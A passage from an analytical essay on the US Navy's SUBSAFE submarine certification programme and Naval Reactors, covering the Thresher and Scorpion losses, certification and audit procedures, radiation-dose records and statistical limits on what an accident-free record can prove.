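In June 1963 the Navy told the public that flooding in the engine room was the "most probable" cause. The court was more cautious in its full report, which the Navy classified. It warned that conjecture might be "stretched too far and become accepted as fact", and it listed other possible sources of flooding, including a burst flexible hose, a bad casting and hidden damage from earlier shock tests. Forty years later Sullivan told Congress that the Navy still did not know the exact cause.

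In the main rival account, the electrical failure came first. Bruce Rule, a former acoustic analyst for naval intelligence, argued from the underwater recordings that an electrical fault stopped the reactor's main coolant pumps and shut the reactor down. He held that a jet of seawater at that depth would have been loud enough to record, and that the recordings contain no such sound before the hull collapsed. *Thresher*'s partial message to *Skylark* began "Minor difficulties", according to NAVSEA (2024), which is an odd way to describe a jet of water in the engine room. But whoever sent the message may not yet have known how bad things were. The known bad joints support the Navy's version, as does the trouble Navy crews had already had with brazed joints in other submarines.

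The Navy began releasing more of the inquiry's records in 2020, after James Bryant, a retired submarine captain, sued for them. The argument continues because nobody has recovered a part that shows whether a pipe or a switchboard failed first.

Both accounts include the reactor shutdown, and the court listed poor operating procedures for flooding and loss of reactor power among the probable causes. Its members thought that if the main turbines had kept driving the boat much beyond 9.12 that morning, she could have surfaced despite almost any pipe rupture. Martin reports that within weeks the Navy changed its emergency procedures so that, after a shutdown, crews could leave some valves open and use the plant's remaining heat for propulsion. Rickover issued a new instruction on operating the reactors.

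*Thresher* did not have a reactor accident. The reactor apparently shut down to protect itself, as designed, and that took away one of the crew's two ways to reach the surface. Naval Reactors had been strict about its own part of the ship, where Rickover insisted on welded joints instead of brazed ones. But protecting one system can cause another to fail, and a programme responsible for only one of them may not see this.

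The inquiry also gives some support to the neglect argument, at least for the years before 1963. Rear Admiral Brockett, who headed the Bureau of Ships, told Congress that the Navy had advanced its submarines' offensive and defensive capabilities too fast and that safety had not kept pace. The court blamed no individual. Its members added that many of the shortcomings "would not have come to notice had THRESHER not been lost".

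### Who started the programme

Leveson writes that Rickover gathered his staff after the loss and ordered them to design a programme to prevent another, ready by June and in operation by December. These dates fit the Navy's records, which show that SUBSAFE began on 3 June, 54 days after the sinking, and that the Bureau of Ships issued its certification rules in a letter on 20 December.

The Navy's accounts do not support the rest of the story. Martin credits the Bureau of Ships with setting up the task group that carried out the recommendations of the court and of a separate board on *Thresher*'s design. When the Secretary of the Navy introduced his admirals to Congress that summer, he credited Brockett with the task group and Rickover with the new reactor instruction. Sullivan's history of the programme does not mention Rickover. Leveson cites no document for her version, but she thanks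 a rear admiral and two others for information about SUBSAFE, so it may be a story that people in the programme tell. Rickover's office was part of the Bureau of Ships, and he may well have pushed for the programme, but on this evidence he did not order it.

The two programmes are somewhat more independent as evidence if the Bureau founded SUBSAFE, although they still share a navy and a fleet. If Rickover had founded both, they would count almost as a single success and might show only what one unusual man could do.

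### What the Navy certifies

A certificate covers only watertightness and recovery from flooding, for which the Navy wants what it calls "maximum reasonable assurance". Other programmes deal with fire, weapons, the reactor and occupational health. Leveson thinks people accept such strict rules partly because the extra work is limited to a narrow, clearly defined area. A certified submarine can still burn or blow up. One of USS *Scorpion*'s own torpedoes probably destroyed her in 1968, though she was not certified.

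SUBSAFE applies to the parts of a submarine inside its certification boundary. For each class of submarine, a set of boundary books lists these parts: the pressure hull, the pipes and valves that hold or touch seawater, and the systems the crew need to get back to the surface. An engineer can look up a valve to find out whether SUBSAFE applies to it. The Navy has redrawn the boundary as recovery equipment has improved.

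Software needed a different approach. The *Seawolf* and *Virginia* submarines steer by computer, and the Navy told NASA (2002) how it was preparing to certify the software. A team had drawn up ten rules for programs that control critical functions, and the overriding rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. In 2004 the Navy issued a separate manual for these systems, with the same standard of assurance as SUBSAFE.

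Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies design, material, fabrication and testing. Certifying the design means checking the drawings and specifications against SUBSAFE's requirements. Material certification shows that the right metal is in the right place, and NAVSEA claims that its records can go back as far as the mine. Fabrication certification covers the procedure for each weld, the qualifications of each welder and the calibration of instruments such as torque wrenches. Testing starts with single components and ends with sea trials, and for some components engineers break samples to measure their strength.

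The proof in each area is objective quality evidence (OQE), a verifiable statement of fact about quality, based on observation, measurement or test. A weld record or a pressure reading on a signed form counts, but an experienced foreman's confidence in his team does not. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy will not certify anything without OQE, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". In 1963, investigators found incomplete records, or none, for some of the work on *Thresher* and some of her critical materials, which helps explain the rule. The rule can be wasteful, since a yard may have to redo or retest a good weld because somebody lost the form.

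A certificate covers a submarine as she was on a particular day, but people will take her apart many times in the following decades. Under re-entry control, the yard must open a record before anyone disturbs a certified part, listing the work and the standards it must meet. The people who authorise, perform and certify the work all sign the record, and nobody may close it until an independent person has reviewed it.

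Some parts wear out even when no one works on them, so a set of maintenance cards prescribes when, where and how to inspect or test each critical item, and what result is acceptable. If a submarine misses a required inspection, the Navy can forbid her to submerge unless NAVSEA grants a waiver. The cards date from 1969, when the Navy wanted to run USS *Queenfish* for an extra year between overhauls and needed evidence that she was still sound.

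### Audits and bad news

A certification audit examines one submarine. At the end of construction or a major overhaul, auditors check a planned sample of its records and some of the installed equipment. A functional audit examines an organisation, including its written procedures and work in progress. Only authorised firms may do repair and maintenance work on board. In *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, the deputy director of the SUBSAFE office explains that the Navy publishes a list of these firms every year and audits each one every two years (Schaffer 2015). Suppliers of new parts do not have to be on the list, and the Navy relies on its purchasing rules to control them.

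Before 1986 the Navy audited only individual ships. It added functional audits after a review found complacency. Headquarters now also undergoes an audit every two years.

An audit team usually has 20 to 30 people, and Leveson reports that about four-fifths of them come from other SUBSAFE organisations. A shipyard inspector who finds a fault in another organisation's records one year may have his own audited the next. Auditors can record a finding only for a clear breach of a requirement, and must label any other concern an operational improvement. This protects the yard from auditors' personal preferences, but it also makes audits better at finding breaches of requirements than flaws in the requirements themselves.

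The yard must send headquarters a first report within 24 hours of the discovery of a significant breach or defect, giving the apparent cause and what the yard has already done about it. NASA's team learned at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine that the full report must follow within ten days. Portsmouth held about 140 inquiries a year into faults outside the reactor plant. Each begins with statements from the people involved. An agreement with the union bars managers from using the results to discipline a worker, but a worker who hides a mistake can face discipline.

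The union agreement partly solves a problem that Naval Reactors also has, where people report their own faults to an office that can end their careers. It gives a Portsmouth worker a definite promise to rely on, but the promise covers only what comes out of the inquiry. The worker may still worry about his reputation or about who gets the next good job.

### Who can stop a certificate

SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. Its staff call this the separation of powers, or the three-legged stool. Programme managers are responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs are acceptable, and programme managers may choose only from those designs. The safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE, audits everyone, and can challenge the other two offices. Naval Reactors, by contrast, makes one director responsible for both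 safety and delivery.

The arrangement matters most at certification. The programme manager uses a checklist to collect the required documents. Once the other two offices have reviewed and approved them, the manager presents the package to a senior official with representatives of both offices present. The official has to confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. Sullivan told Congress that each participant can stop the process until the problem is resolved. If the official certifies the submarine, it goes to sea for trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted operations.

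In 2002 the offices were less separate than the comparison to a stool suggests. Rear Admiral Phil Davis was in charge of both buying new submarines and certifying them. He also headed the directorate that supported submarines in service, where the safety office reported to him. The safety office's separate route to the head of the Navy therefore ran through someone responsible for delivering submarines. The technical authority reported through a different admiral, which was probably the more important protection.

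The technical authority also decides on exceptions. The Navy does not normally waive the main SUBSAFE requirements for a new submarine. The rare exceptions need a sound technical reason and the agreement of both the technical authority and the safety office. The Navy is more flexible with submarines in service. After analysis, engineers may approve a "departure from specification" with a condition, such as a limit on depth or speed until the fault is repaired. Shipyards may decide on some small departures themselves, within limits that the technical authority has set in writing.

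SUBSAFE does allow exceptions but, unlike NASA's programme managers, a submarine manager who is behind schedule has to persuade an engineer who is not under the same schedule pressure. NASA's team also noted that the safety office is fairly well protected from budget pressure, because a submarine cannot go on a mission without a certificate. This partly answers Biber's worry about goals that outsiders cannot measure. The Navy cannot measure the accidents that SUBSAFE prevents, but it can easily see when a certificate is missing.

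### Certifying without probabilities

Civil nuclear engineers, among others, use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a disaster is. Analysts list the events that could lead to it, assign a probability to each, and combine the probabilities into an overall figure, such as one core meltdown in 100,000 years of operation.

SUBSAFE does not accept such figures as evidence. Leveson explains that OQE must be verifiable, and nobody can usually verify these figures. An inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe wall but cannot observe a one-in-a-million chance. A manager in a hurry might also find an assumption that produces the desired figure. The submarine builders do use probabilities elsewhere. NASA's team found that engineers at Electric Boat, one of the two builders, ran reliability simulations, estimated rates of human error, and placed hazards on a grid of likelihood against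 severity. They could use these methods to improve a design, but not in place of the records required for certification.

An invented calculation shows a strong objection to leaving probabilities out, and also why the Navy might distrust them. Suppose the chance of serious flooding on a deep dive is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing propulsion is 1 in 100, and the chance that the ballast system fails is 1 in 100. If these are independent, the chance of all three on one dive is

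1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

But if flooding always shorts out the equipment that keeps the reactor running, and the air system always freezes at depth, then every serious flood is fatal and the chance of a fatal flood is 1 in 1,000. An analyst who missed these connections would have underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000. One who looked for them might have found that a single broken pipe could disable both ways of getting to the surface. Checking each joint and valve against its own specification would not reveal this, however good the records are.

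SUBSAFE deals with the problem by changing its requirements when someone discovers such a connection, as the Navy did after *Thresher*. That works best for an organisation that builds the same kind of machine for decades. NASA's team repeatedly noted how much the Navy relies on experience from earlier submarines. Without that experience, a list of requirements can omit an important danger, and even perfect evidence of compliance would not reveal the omission.

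### One valve, from purchase to certificate

Suppose that during a ten-month modernisation at Portsmouth, inspectors find a seawater valve that no longer closes tightly enough. The boundary book lists the valve, so SUBSAFE applies. The table lists the main records for replacing it, based on the procedures that NASA and Sullivan describe.

| Step | Record | Who signs or answers for it |
|---|---|---|
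| Purchase | Contract with the SUBSAFE requirements; test results for the metal | Buyer, supplier and original mill |
| Receipt | Inspection report, with the yard's own check of the alloy | Receipt inspector |
| Authorisation | Re-entry control form; work instructions | Person who authorises the work |
| Installation | Weld and assembly records; the welder's qualification | Welder or mechanic |
| Inspection | Results of non-destructive tests, such as an X-ray of the weld | Inspector |
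| Testing | Pressure and operating test forms | Person who performs the test |
| Closing the record | Complete re-entry package | Independent reviewer, then the yard's quality assurance office |
| Certifying the yard's work | Certification package | NAVSEA |
| Renewal | Reinstated SUBSAFE certificate | The fleet's submarine commander |

Before anyone installs the valve, a worker can check its markings against a Navy database to confirm that it is the certified part. If a dimension is slightly wrong, the mechanic can't just file it down. The yard must request a departure from specification, and the approval is added to the other papers.

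The yard does its own audits first, and at least 95 per cent of its re-entry packages must be complete before it asks for NAVSEA's audit. NAVSEA's auditors check a broad sample and also trace at least three critical components back to the raw material. The yard should not be able to predict which components they will choose. If they choose a valve, they will ask who installed it, where that person's training records are, who witnessed the test, and where the test results for that batch of metal are.

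The crew then spend several days operating the submarine at the pier, cut off from shore. Before they start, the crew, their squadron, the yard, the programme manager and the headquarters offices must all agree that the submarine is ready. After sea trials, NAVSEA certifies the yard's work to the fleet's submarine commander. The commander confirms that the parts the yard did not touch are still in order, and reinstates the certificate. If the job had been part of a stay of less than six months, the yard and the fleet would have audited it instead of NAVSEA, which would have relied on its regular audit of the yard.

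Schaffer describes three cases that show how a bad part could still get through. In one, a 1987 Navy specification for pipe required a commercial standard plus some additional tests. The body that wrote the commercial standard later made some of its tests optional and dropped others. The Navy still wanted those tests, but its suppliers and its own receipt inspectors thought they were no longer required. No one had lied, and everyone who read the paperwork accepted it. Yards installed the pipe in critical places on several submarines.

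The other honest failure concerned a nickel-copper alloy that gets much of its strength from aluminium. Some of the aluminium burns off when the mill starts to melt the metal, so the supplier used to add extra. It later stopped because workers cut off the affected end of the ingot anyway. But the weak part was now longer, and nobody retrained the worker who did the cutting. The mill took its test samples from further along the ingot, so the results were accurate for the good metal but didn't cover the weak end. The Navy had to use hardness tests and statistical studies to be confident that none of the suspect metal was in a critical place, a kind of inference that certification usually avoids.

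In the third case, a distributor forged its records, and the Navy discovered the forgery when someone compared them with the mill's copies. That check works only if a second copy exists and someone asks for it.

### Leveson's explanation of the success

Leveson offers several hypotheses about why SUBSAFE works. The requirements are clear and written down. Senior managers are willing to refuse a programme manager who asks for relief from the requirements, and they accept audits of their own work. The audits are used for learning as well as checking, and the programme does not depend on one person's character. She also emphasises training. Every year, everyone from new workers to three-star admirals learns about *Thresher* again, and Schaffer adds that they have to pass an exam. At headquarters, people listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior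 managers also join sea trials, so their own lives depend on the work.

One of her stories comes from Walt Cantrell, a retired admiral. Sceptical visitors from NASA picked a sailor at random on a submarine and asked him about SUBSAFE, and he gave a complete and correct account. This is a good sign that the training reaches the crews, although it is only one sailor, and Cantrell was proud of the programme.

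Leveson wrote the chapter partly to show that her own theory of safety works, and she did not compare SUBSAFE with programmes that had the same features and failed. She calls the separation of powers the cornerstone of SUBSAFE, but the Navy did not set up the independent safety office until September 1985, and it lost no certified submarine in the 22 years before that either. The office may have stopped a decline, since reviewers in the 1980s found yards treating requirements as goals, but it cannot explain the earlier record.

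Better equipment may explain much of the safety gains after the loss of *Thresher*. The Navy gradually replaced brazed joints with welded ones, fitted a new emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks, and gave crews levers to shut the seawater valves from one place. SUBSAFE's records help keep those improvements in working order, but a submarine with sound pipes and a ballast system that does not freeze would have been much safer than *Thresher* even with worse paperwork.

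## What the accident records show

Better equipment and stricter paperwork are rival explanations for the Navy's safety success, but the strength of the evidence for that success varies. It is strongest for radiation doses, which the Navy has measured in hundreds of thousands of people. It is weaker for submarine losses and weakest for reactor accidents, because the Navy has recorded none.

In May 2026 Naval Reactors published four reports on the previous year. Its own staff wrote them and its director, Admiral Houston, approved them. At the end of 2025 the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers with two reactors each, and three old submarines moored at Charleston, South Carolina, for training. With one land-based prototype in New York, that makes about 96 reactors.

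### Doses to sailors and shipyard workers

The rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American gets about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026) report in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* that the combined dose of all the sailors and shipyard workers the Navy monitored fell from 22,333 rem in 1966, the worst year, to 340 rem in 2025, even though the Navy now has 17 per cent more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. The average shipyard worker's dose fell from 0.52 rem to 0.009 rem over the same period.

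Early radiation exposures were high by later standards. In each of 1965 and 1966, more than 500 shipyard workers received over 5 rem. Federal rules then allowed up to 12 rem in a year, at no more than 3 rem a quarter, if the worker's lifetime total was low enough. Even so, 37 people exceeded the quarterly limit, including one who received 9.7 rem. In 1967 Naval Reactors adopted an annual limit of 5 rem, which did not apply to civilian plants until 1994. Nobody in the programme has exceeded it since 1968, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1980.

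Part of the recent fall in recorded radiation dose comes from a change in measurement. The fleet's total dropped from 669 rem to 213 between 2008 and 2010, as it switched to a new kind of dosimeter. The Navy now also subtracts natural background radiation from the readings. Some of the drop may be real, since the Navy tightened its control level for ships' crews in 2010, but comparing 2025 with 2005 overstates the improvement. The new dosimeters cannot explain the much larger fall between 1966 and 1979, from 22,333 rem to about 3,550.

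In 2024 the 95 licensed civilian power reactors in the United States gave 81,608 monitored people a total of 4,903 rem, an average of 0.06 rem each, compared with 0.006 rem in the Navy. Naval reactors have an advantage because they are smaller and modern ones need refuelling at most once in the life of the ship, whereas civilian crews open their reactors every year or two. Averages also fall when an employer monitors many people who receive almost nothing. This has less effect on counts of high doses. Since 1980, civilian workers have received more than 2 rem in a year about 65,000 times, and naval workers never have. Most of those civilian cases date from the 1980s, and the total civilian dose has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1983, though the Navy reduced its doses earlier.

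Outsiders have checked the dose figures, though mostly decades ago. In the late 1970s two researchers working with the *Boston Globe* claimed that nuclear workers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard were dying of leukaemia at five times the expected rate. Congress told the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to investigate, and a panel of independent experts oversaw the work. NIOSH found no such excess and identified errors in the original study. It also examined the shipyard's dose records in 1983 and judged them complete and reasonably accurate. The GAO reached a similar view of the laboratories' records in 1991.

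Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have since followed as many as 437,937 shipyard workers. They found that radiation workers died of cancer less often than colleagues who did no radiation work. Cancers of the airways were an exception, which smoking and asbestos may explain. In 2005, however, NIOSH found that leukaemia deaths at Portsmouth rose slightly with dose, based on only 34 cases.

Studies like these can rule out a large harm but would probably miss one of the size that scientists expect. Mueller and colleagues estimate that detecting the extra lung cancers from an average dose of 1 rem would take more than 500,000 people. The alternative is to calculate the harm from what is known about higher doses. The usual estimate is that if 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, about four more of them will die of cancer, on top of roughly 2,000 who would have done so anyway. The Navy's annual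 totals since 1954 add up to about 302,000 rem, which gives

302,000 × 4/10,000 ≈ 120 deaths

over seven decades, among about 440,000 people. The National Academy of Sciences puts the plausible range at zero to six deaths per 10,000, so the answer could be anywhere from none to about 180. Sailors and shipyard workers received about two-thirds of the total dose in the 1960s and 1970s. A programme can therefore have no reactor accidents and still do some harm, and this one seems to have reduced that harm a great deal.

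The figures on compensation are less reliable. The main table lists 1,902 claims for radiation injury, of which 73 succeeded. But since 2023 Naval Reactors has left out new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs, because it says the department was making awards without scientific justification. According to a footnote, veterans filed 1,640 such claims in 2025 alone and won 128. The Navy has a fair scientific point, since 89 per cent of the lifetime doses in these claims were under 1 rem. Still, the Navy decides which awards the table counts, and a reader who skipped the footnote would miss most of them.

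### Harbours and other workplaces

*Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that since 1971 the whole nuclear fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curie a year within 12 miles of any shore. It compares this to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot.

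The 0.002-curie figure covers only long-lived substances that emit gamma rays, mainly cobalt-60 from corroded pipes, and leaves out tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The ships release less than 1 curie of tritium a year near shore and up to 200 curies a year in all. The omission matters little for health, because tritium's radiation is weak and about 4 million curies of it form naturally each year.

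In 2025 the Navy tested 1,306 samples of harbour mud and found no cobalt-60. In earlier years it had found traces around a few piers. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed the main harbours and its findings agreed with the Navy's, but its latest reports are from 2005. Some states also take samples. An Energy Department laboratory retests at least nine mud samples from each harbour every year, but it is only partly independent, because Naval Reactors belongs to the same department.

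The 1996 closure of two shipyards, Mare Island in California and Charleston in South Carolina, provided a better test. Workers took more than 40,000 samples at each site, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states did their own surveys before agreeing that the sites were clean. The contamination removed from each yard contained about as much radioactivity as a household smoke detector.

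Surveys of the wrecks of *Thresher* and *Scorpion* up to 1998 found low levels of cobalt-60 in the mud around both but no sign that the reactor fuel had leaked. Naval Reactors' own laboratory carried out at least the later surveys.

The other two reports cover the office's laboratories and training sites. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) gives a total dose of 25.4 rem for 2025. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 ordinary injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The rate for American industry in general is 2.6. A lower rate is to be expected because many of the office's staff are engineers and scientists, but the Energy Department sites have also gone 40 years without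 a death at work.

These figures are a more direct test of the neglect argument than the accident record, because preventing floods and reactor accidents also protects the mission. A shipyard welder who develops cancer thirty years later does not harm the mission, and neither does cobalt in harbour mud. In Biber's terms, protecting workers and harbours is a secondary goal, and Naval Reactors has measured and improved its performance on it for decades. It has some selfish reason to do so, because towns and foreign governments might refuse to let its ships in if they feared contamination. Even so, the neglect argument would lead us to expect less effort.

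### Counting lost submarines

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, "an average of one every three years". It has lost one since, *Scorpion*, which it does not count against SUBSAFE because the submarine was not certified. Leveson gives 15 for the earlier period. The two counts may treat a doubtful case differently, such as *Thresher*, whose loss ended the period, or *Squalus*, which sank in 1939 and returned to service under another name. Using 15 instead of 16 changes the average only slightly, from one loss every 3.0 years to one every 3.2.

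The dates matter more. The period includes both world wars, when crews trained in a hurry and ships sailed without lights. In 1942, for example, an American escort vessel rammed and sank the submarine *S-26* at night. It also includes the primitive boats of the 1910s. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years: *Cochino* to a battery explosion and fire in 1949, *Stickleback* to a collision in 1958, and *Thresher*. That is one every six years, half the rate that Sullivan quoted. If it had continued for the 63 years since, the Navy would have lost

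3/18 × 63 ≈ 10 submarines.

The certified fleet has lost no submarines. If the true rate were still one loss every six years, the chance of that would be about 1 in 36,000, but this figure treats the old rate as exactly known when it is based on only three losses. A fairer test is to assume the risk never changed and calculate the chance that three losses spread at random over 81 years would all fall in the first 18, which is (18/81)³, or about 1 in 90. The earlier period also ends where it does because of *Thresher*, and without her the chance is (18/81)², or about 1 in 20. The risk probably did fall, but the evidence is much weaker than a comparison of ten expected losses with none suggests.

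The comparison also favours SUBSAFE because it counts *Cochino*, lost to a fire, and *Stickleback*, lost to a collision, although the programme covers neither kind of accident. Only *Thresher* was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE exists to prevent, and at a rate of one in 18 years we would expect three or four such losses since. Counting only lost submarines also leaves out USS *Miami*, which the Navy scrapped after a shipyard worker set fire to her in dry dock in 2012.

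A rate per calendar year doesn't account for the size of the fleet, so losses per boat-year (one submarine in service for one year) are a fairer measure. The US Navy had very roughly 100 submarines in an average year both before and after 1963, so using boat-years hardly changes the American comparison. The rate before 1963 was about one loss per 600 boat-years. Days at depth would be a better measure still, because nuclear submarines spend far more time submerged than the diesel boats of the 1950s did, but patrol schedules are largely secret.

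Boat-years matter more in comparisons with Britain and France, whose fleets are much smaller. Both certify their submarines under their own rules.

| Navy | Submarines sunk by accident since 1945 | Nuclear submarines in service since | Nuclear submarines lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Cochino* (1949), *Stickleback* (1958), *Thresher* (1963), *Scorpion* (1968) | 1954 | 2 |
| Britain | *Truculent* (1950), *Affray* (1951), *Sidon* (1955), *Artemis* (1971, at her berth) | 1963 | 0 |
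| France | *2326* (1946), *Sibylle* (1952), *Minerve* (1968), *Eurydice* (1970) | 1971 | 0 |

Each of the three navies lost four submarines, and their losses stopped between 1968 and 1971. Only the US Navy had SUBSAFE. The most likely common causes are better steel and welding, the retirement of old diesel boats, and lessons from their own and each other's disasters. Britain is not a fully independent case, since its first nuclear submarine had an American reactor and the two navies share a good deal.

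The British and French records are also short. The two navies have operated nuclear submarines for about 1,200 boat-years, by a rough count from the boats' dates of service, and have lost none. At the old American loss rate, they would be expected to have lost about two, and the chance of losing none would be about 1 in 7. Their records don't prove that other rules work as well as SUBSAFE, but they make it hard to credit SUBSAFE with the whole American improvement.

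### What no reactor accidents can prove

Suppose a reactor has a fixed chance *r* of a serious accident in any year, and accidents are independent. The chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is then about e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent. This gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is

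r ≈ 3/N.

By 2003 Naval Reactors had 5,400 reactor-years of experience without an accident, enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. About 96 reactors have run for the 22 years since, which raises the total to about 7,500 reactor-years and lowers the bound to about 1 in 2,500. The same calculation for roughly 6,000 boat-years of SUBSAFE-certified submarines gives a bound of about 1 in 2,000 per boat-year.

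The NRC's objective for civilian reactors is less than one core-damaging accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show from its record alone that it meets this objective. At the present pace, that would take more than another 230 years.

American civilian power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and one of them, at Three Mile Island, has partly melted. No Navy reactor has, but this is only weak evidence that the Navy is safer. If the two fleets were equally risky, a single accident would have a 40 per cent chance of being civilian, because civilian reactors account for that share of the combined 12,500 reactor-years. Some would also count Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor near Detroit whose fuel partly melted in 1966. On the same assumption, the chance that two accidents would both be civilian is 16 per cent.

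The reactor-years also differ. A civilian reactor runs near full power for most of the year, while a submarine's is much smaller and often idles or sits shut down in port. But a naval reactor has to change power quickly and withstand shock in battle. Mueller and colleagues note that naval fuel is therefore designed for much harsher conditions than civilian fuel. The total also mixes reactors from the 1950s with those in the newest submarines, and a safe year in *Nautilus* is weak evidence about a design that went to sea half a century later. Counting only the newer designs would loosen the bound.

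The clean record rules out a very unsafe programme. If the true rate were 1 in 500, the Navy would have had about 15 accidents by now. The Soviet navy, whose reactors were mostly of the same general type, had several. But the record cannot show whether the risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 100,000, and that difference matters a great deal to people living near a naval base.

Evidence about process can help because small failures happen often enough to count. Suppose a core can melt only if two independent safeguards both fail, and each fails one time in a hundred when needed. The accident would happen once in 10,000 demands, too rarely to measure directly, but a few hundred tests of each safeguard would give a fair estimate of both failure rates. This is why the thousands of minor reports at Naval Reactors and the records of SUBSAFE's audits are valuable evidence. Near disasters are also informative.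 In 2005 the submarine *San Francisco* struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and surfaced. The accident gave better evidence of whether the recovery systems work than another quiet year would have.

The estimate does not hold, though, if one fault can disable both safeguards, as flooding apparently did in *Thresher*. It also depends on truthful test results, because a crew that invents readings can make a failing safeguard look sound for years while the accident count stays the same.

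## Lapses and falsified records inside the two programmes

In 2007 sailors on USS *Hampton* filled in a reactor log with the results of tests they had not done. For 30 years, the head of the laboratory at a foundry in Tacoma passed steel for submarine hulls that had failed its tests. Cases like these matter more than their small number suggests, because both programmes judge safety largely by reading records. In the most serious early lapse, which did not involve false records, the Navy sent a submarine to sea knowing that she had not had her SUBSAFE work.

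### *Scorpion* and the cheap overhaul

After *Thresher*, the Navy had to take its existing submarines out of service for long overhauls before it could certify them. It wanted them back because it was fighting in Vietnam and competing with the Soviet navy. Leveson notes that parts were also scarce, because SUBSAFE's higher standards had reduced the supply of items such as seawater piping. In 1966 Admiral David McDonald, the Chief of Naval Operations, approved a trial of shorter and cheaper overhauls, starting with *Scorpion*. Mark Bradley's *Submiss* (1999), which drew on declassified files, gives the fullest account of the trial. Senator Moynihan, for whom Bradley worked, put the article into the Congressional Record.

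A standard overhaul took almost two years and cost over $20 million. *Scorpion*'s took eight months in 1967 and cost $3.2 million, of which $2.3 million went on refuelling and altering the reactor. That left about $900,000 for the rest of the submarine. The yard was short of workers, so a maintenance ship and *Scorpion*'s own crew did most of the work. She left the yard without a working emergency blow system and without the new controls for shutting seawater valves, two of the main improvements introduced after the loss of *Thresher*. According to a Navy memorandum of April 1968, she was not expected to be fully certified until 1974.

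The Navy compensated by limiting *Scorpion*'s depth. Officers argued that her ordinary ballast system was strong enough if she stayed shallow. She could have gone to 700 feet before *Thresher* sank. SUBSAFE's restrictions cut that to 500, and leaking valves cut it to 300. She left for the Mediterranean in February 1968 with 109 repair orders outstanding, at least one as minor as a latch for the trash disposal unit. In March her captain asked for urgent hull repairs and warned against putting them off for another year. She sank in May with all 99 people on board.

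Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, the Navy's history of the ship, calls the cause a mystery. Sullivan nevertheless told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have mitigated. The court of inquiry had also decided that the missing SUBSAFE work played no part, and it rated the submarine's ability to overcome flooding as "excellent". The court heard from senior officers and from two crewmen who had left the submarine days before it sank. At least one family sent the Navy a dead sailor's letters about the condition of the submarine's equipment, but Bradley found no sign that the court considered them.

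Leveson criticises the deferral, but her account of the sinking supports the Navy's view. She thinks a torpedo exploded inside the torpedo room, and SUBSAFE does not cover weapons. Bradley disputes this because photographs of the wreck show no torpedo damage and the debris comes from the middle of the submarine, above the battery. A Navy study group concluded in 1970 that a battery accident was the most likely cause. Bradley suspects that cold seawater came in first, perhaps through the trash disposal unit, and then reached the battery.

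If a torpedo or the battery exploded without flooding first, a SUBSAFE certificate would not have saved *Scorpion*. If flooding came first, better valve controls and a working emergency blow might have. The Navy's view is probably right, since two of the three explanations support it and the third has less evidence behind it. But Sullivan's statement was too firm, because the cause of the sinking is still unknown.

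The Navy's claim that it has never lost a certified submarine is true but leaves out why *Scorpion* was at sea uncertified. In 1966 the Chief of Naval Operations could postpone certification and accept a depth limit instead, and SUBSAFE had no independent office to object. This decision put an urgent mission ahead of accident prevention, as we would expect from the neglect argument. After the sinking the Navy quietly dropped the short overhauls, and in 1995 NAVSEA told a newspaper that it had no record of a short-overhaul programme.

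The Navy has since responded differently to a similar shortage of shipyard capacity. USS *Boise* was due for an overhaul in 2013, but no yard had room for her. The Cipher Brief's *The Navy is changing the way it does business* reports that she last went to sea in January 2015 and lost her certification to dive about two years later. She stayed tied up for more than a decade. In April 2026 the Navy announced that it would retire her, after spending $800 million on an overhaul that needed another $1.9 billion. This was a costly failure of maintenance, but the Navy retired the submarine rather than let her dive uncertified. It was not fighting a war on the scale of Vietnam, so the rule has not faced the pressure that broke it in 1966.

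### Complacency without a sinking

In 1984 NAVSEA ordered a review of the whole SUBSAFE programme to check whether people were still following it strictly. The independent safety and quality office, which opened in September 1985, soon found discrepancies in certified systems. Several certified components had also broken down. The Navy's chief engineer then sent a group of senior specialists to inspect the places that designed, built and repaired submarines, and the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made their work more urgent. According to Sullivan, they found complacency "fostered by past success", standards that people were beginning to treat as goals, and a lax attitude to some aspects of submarine configuration.

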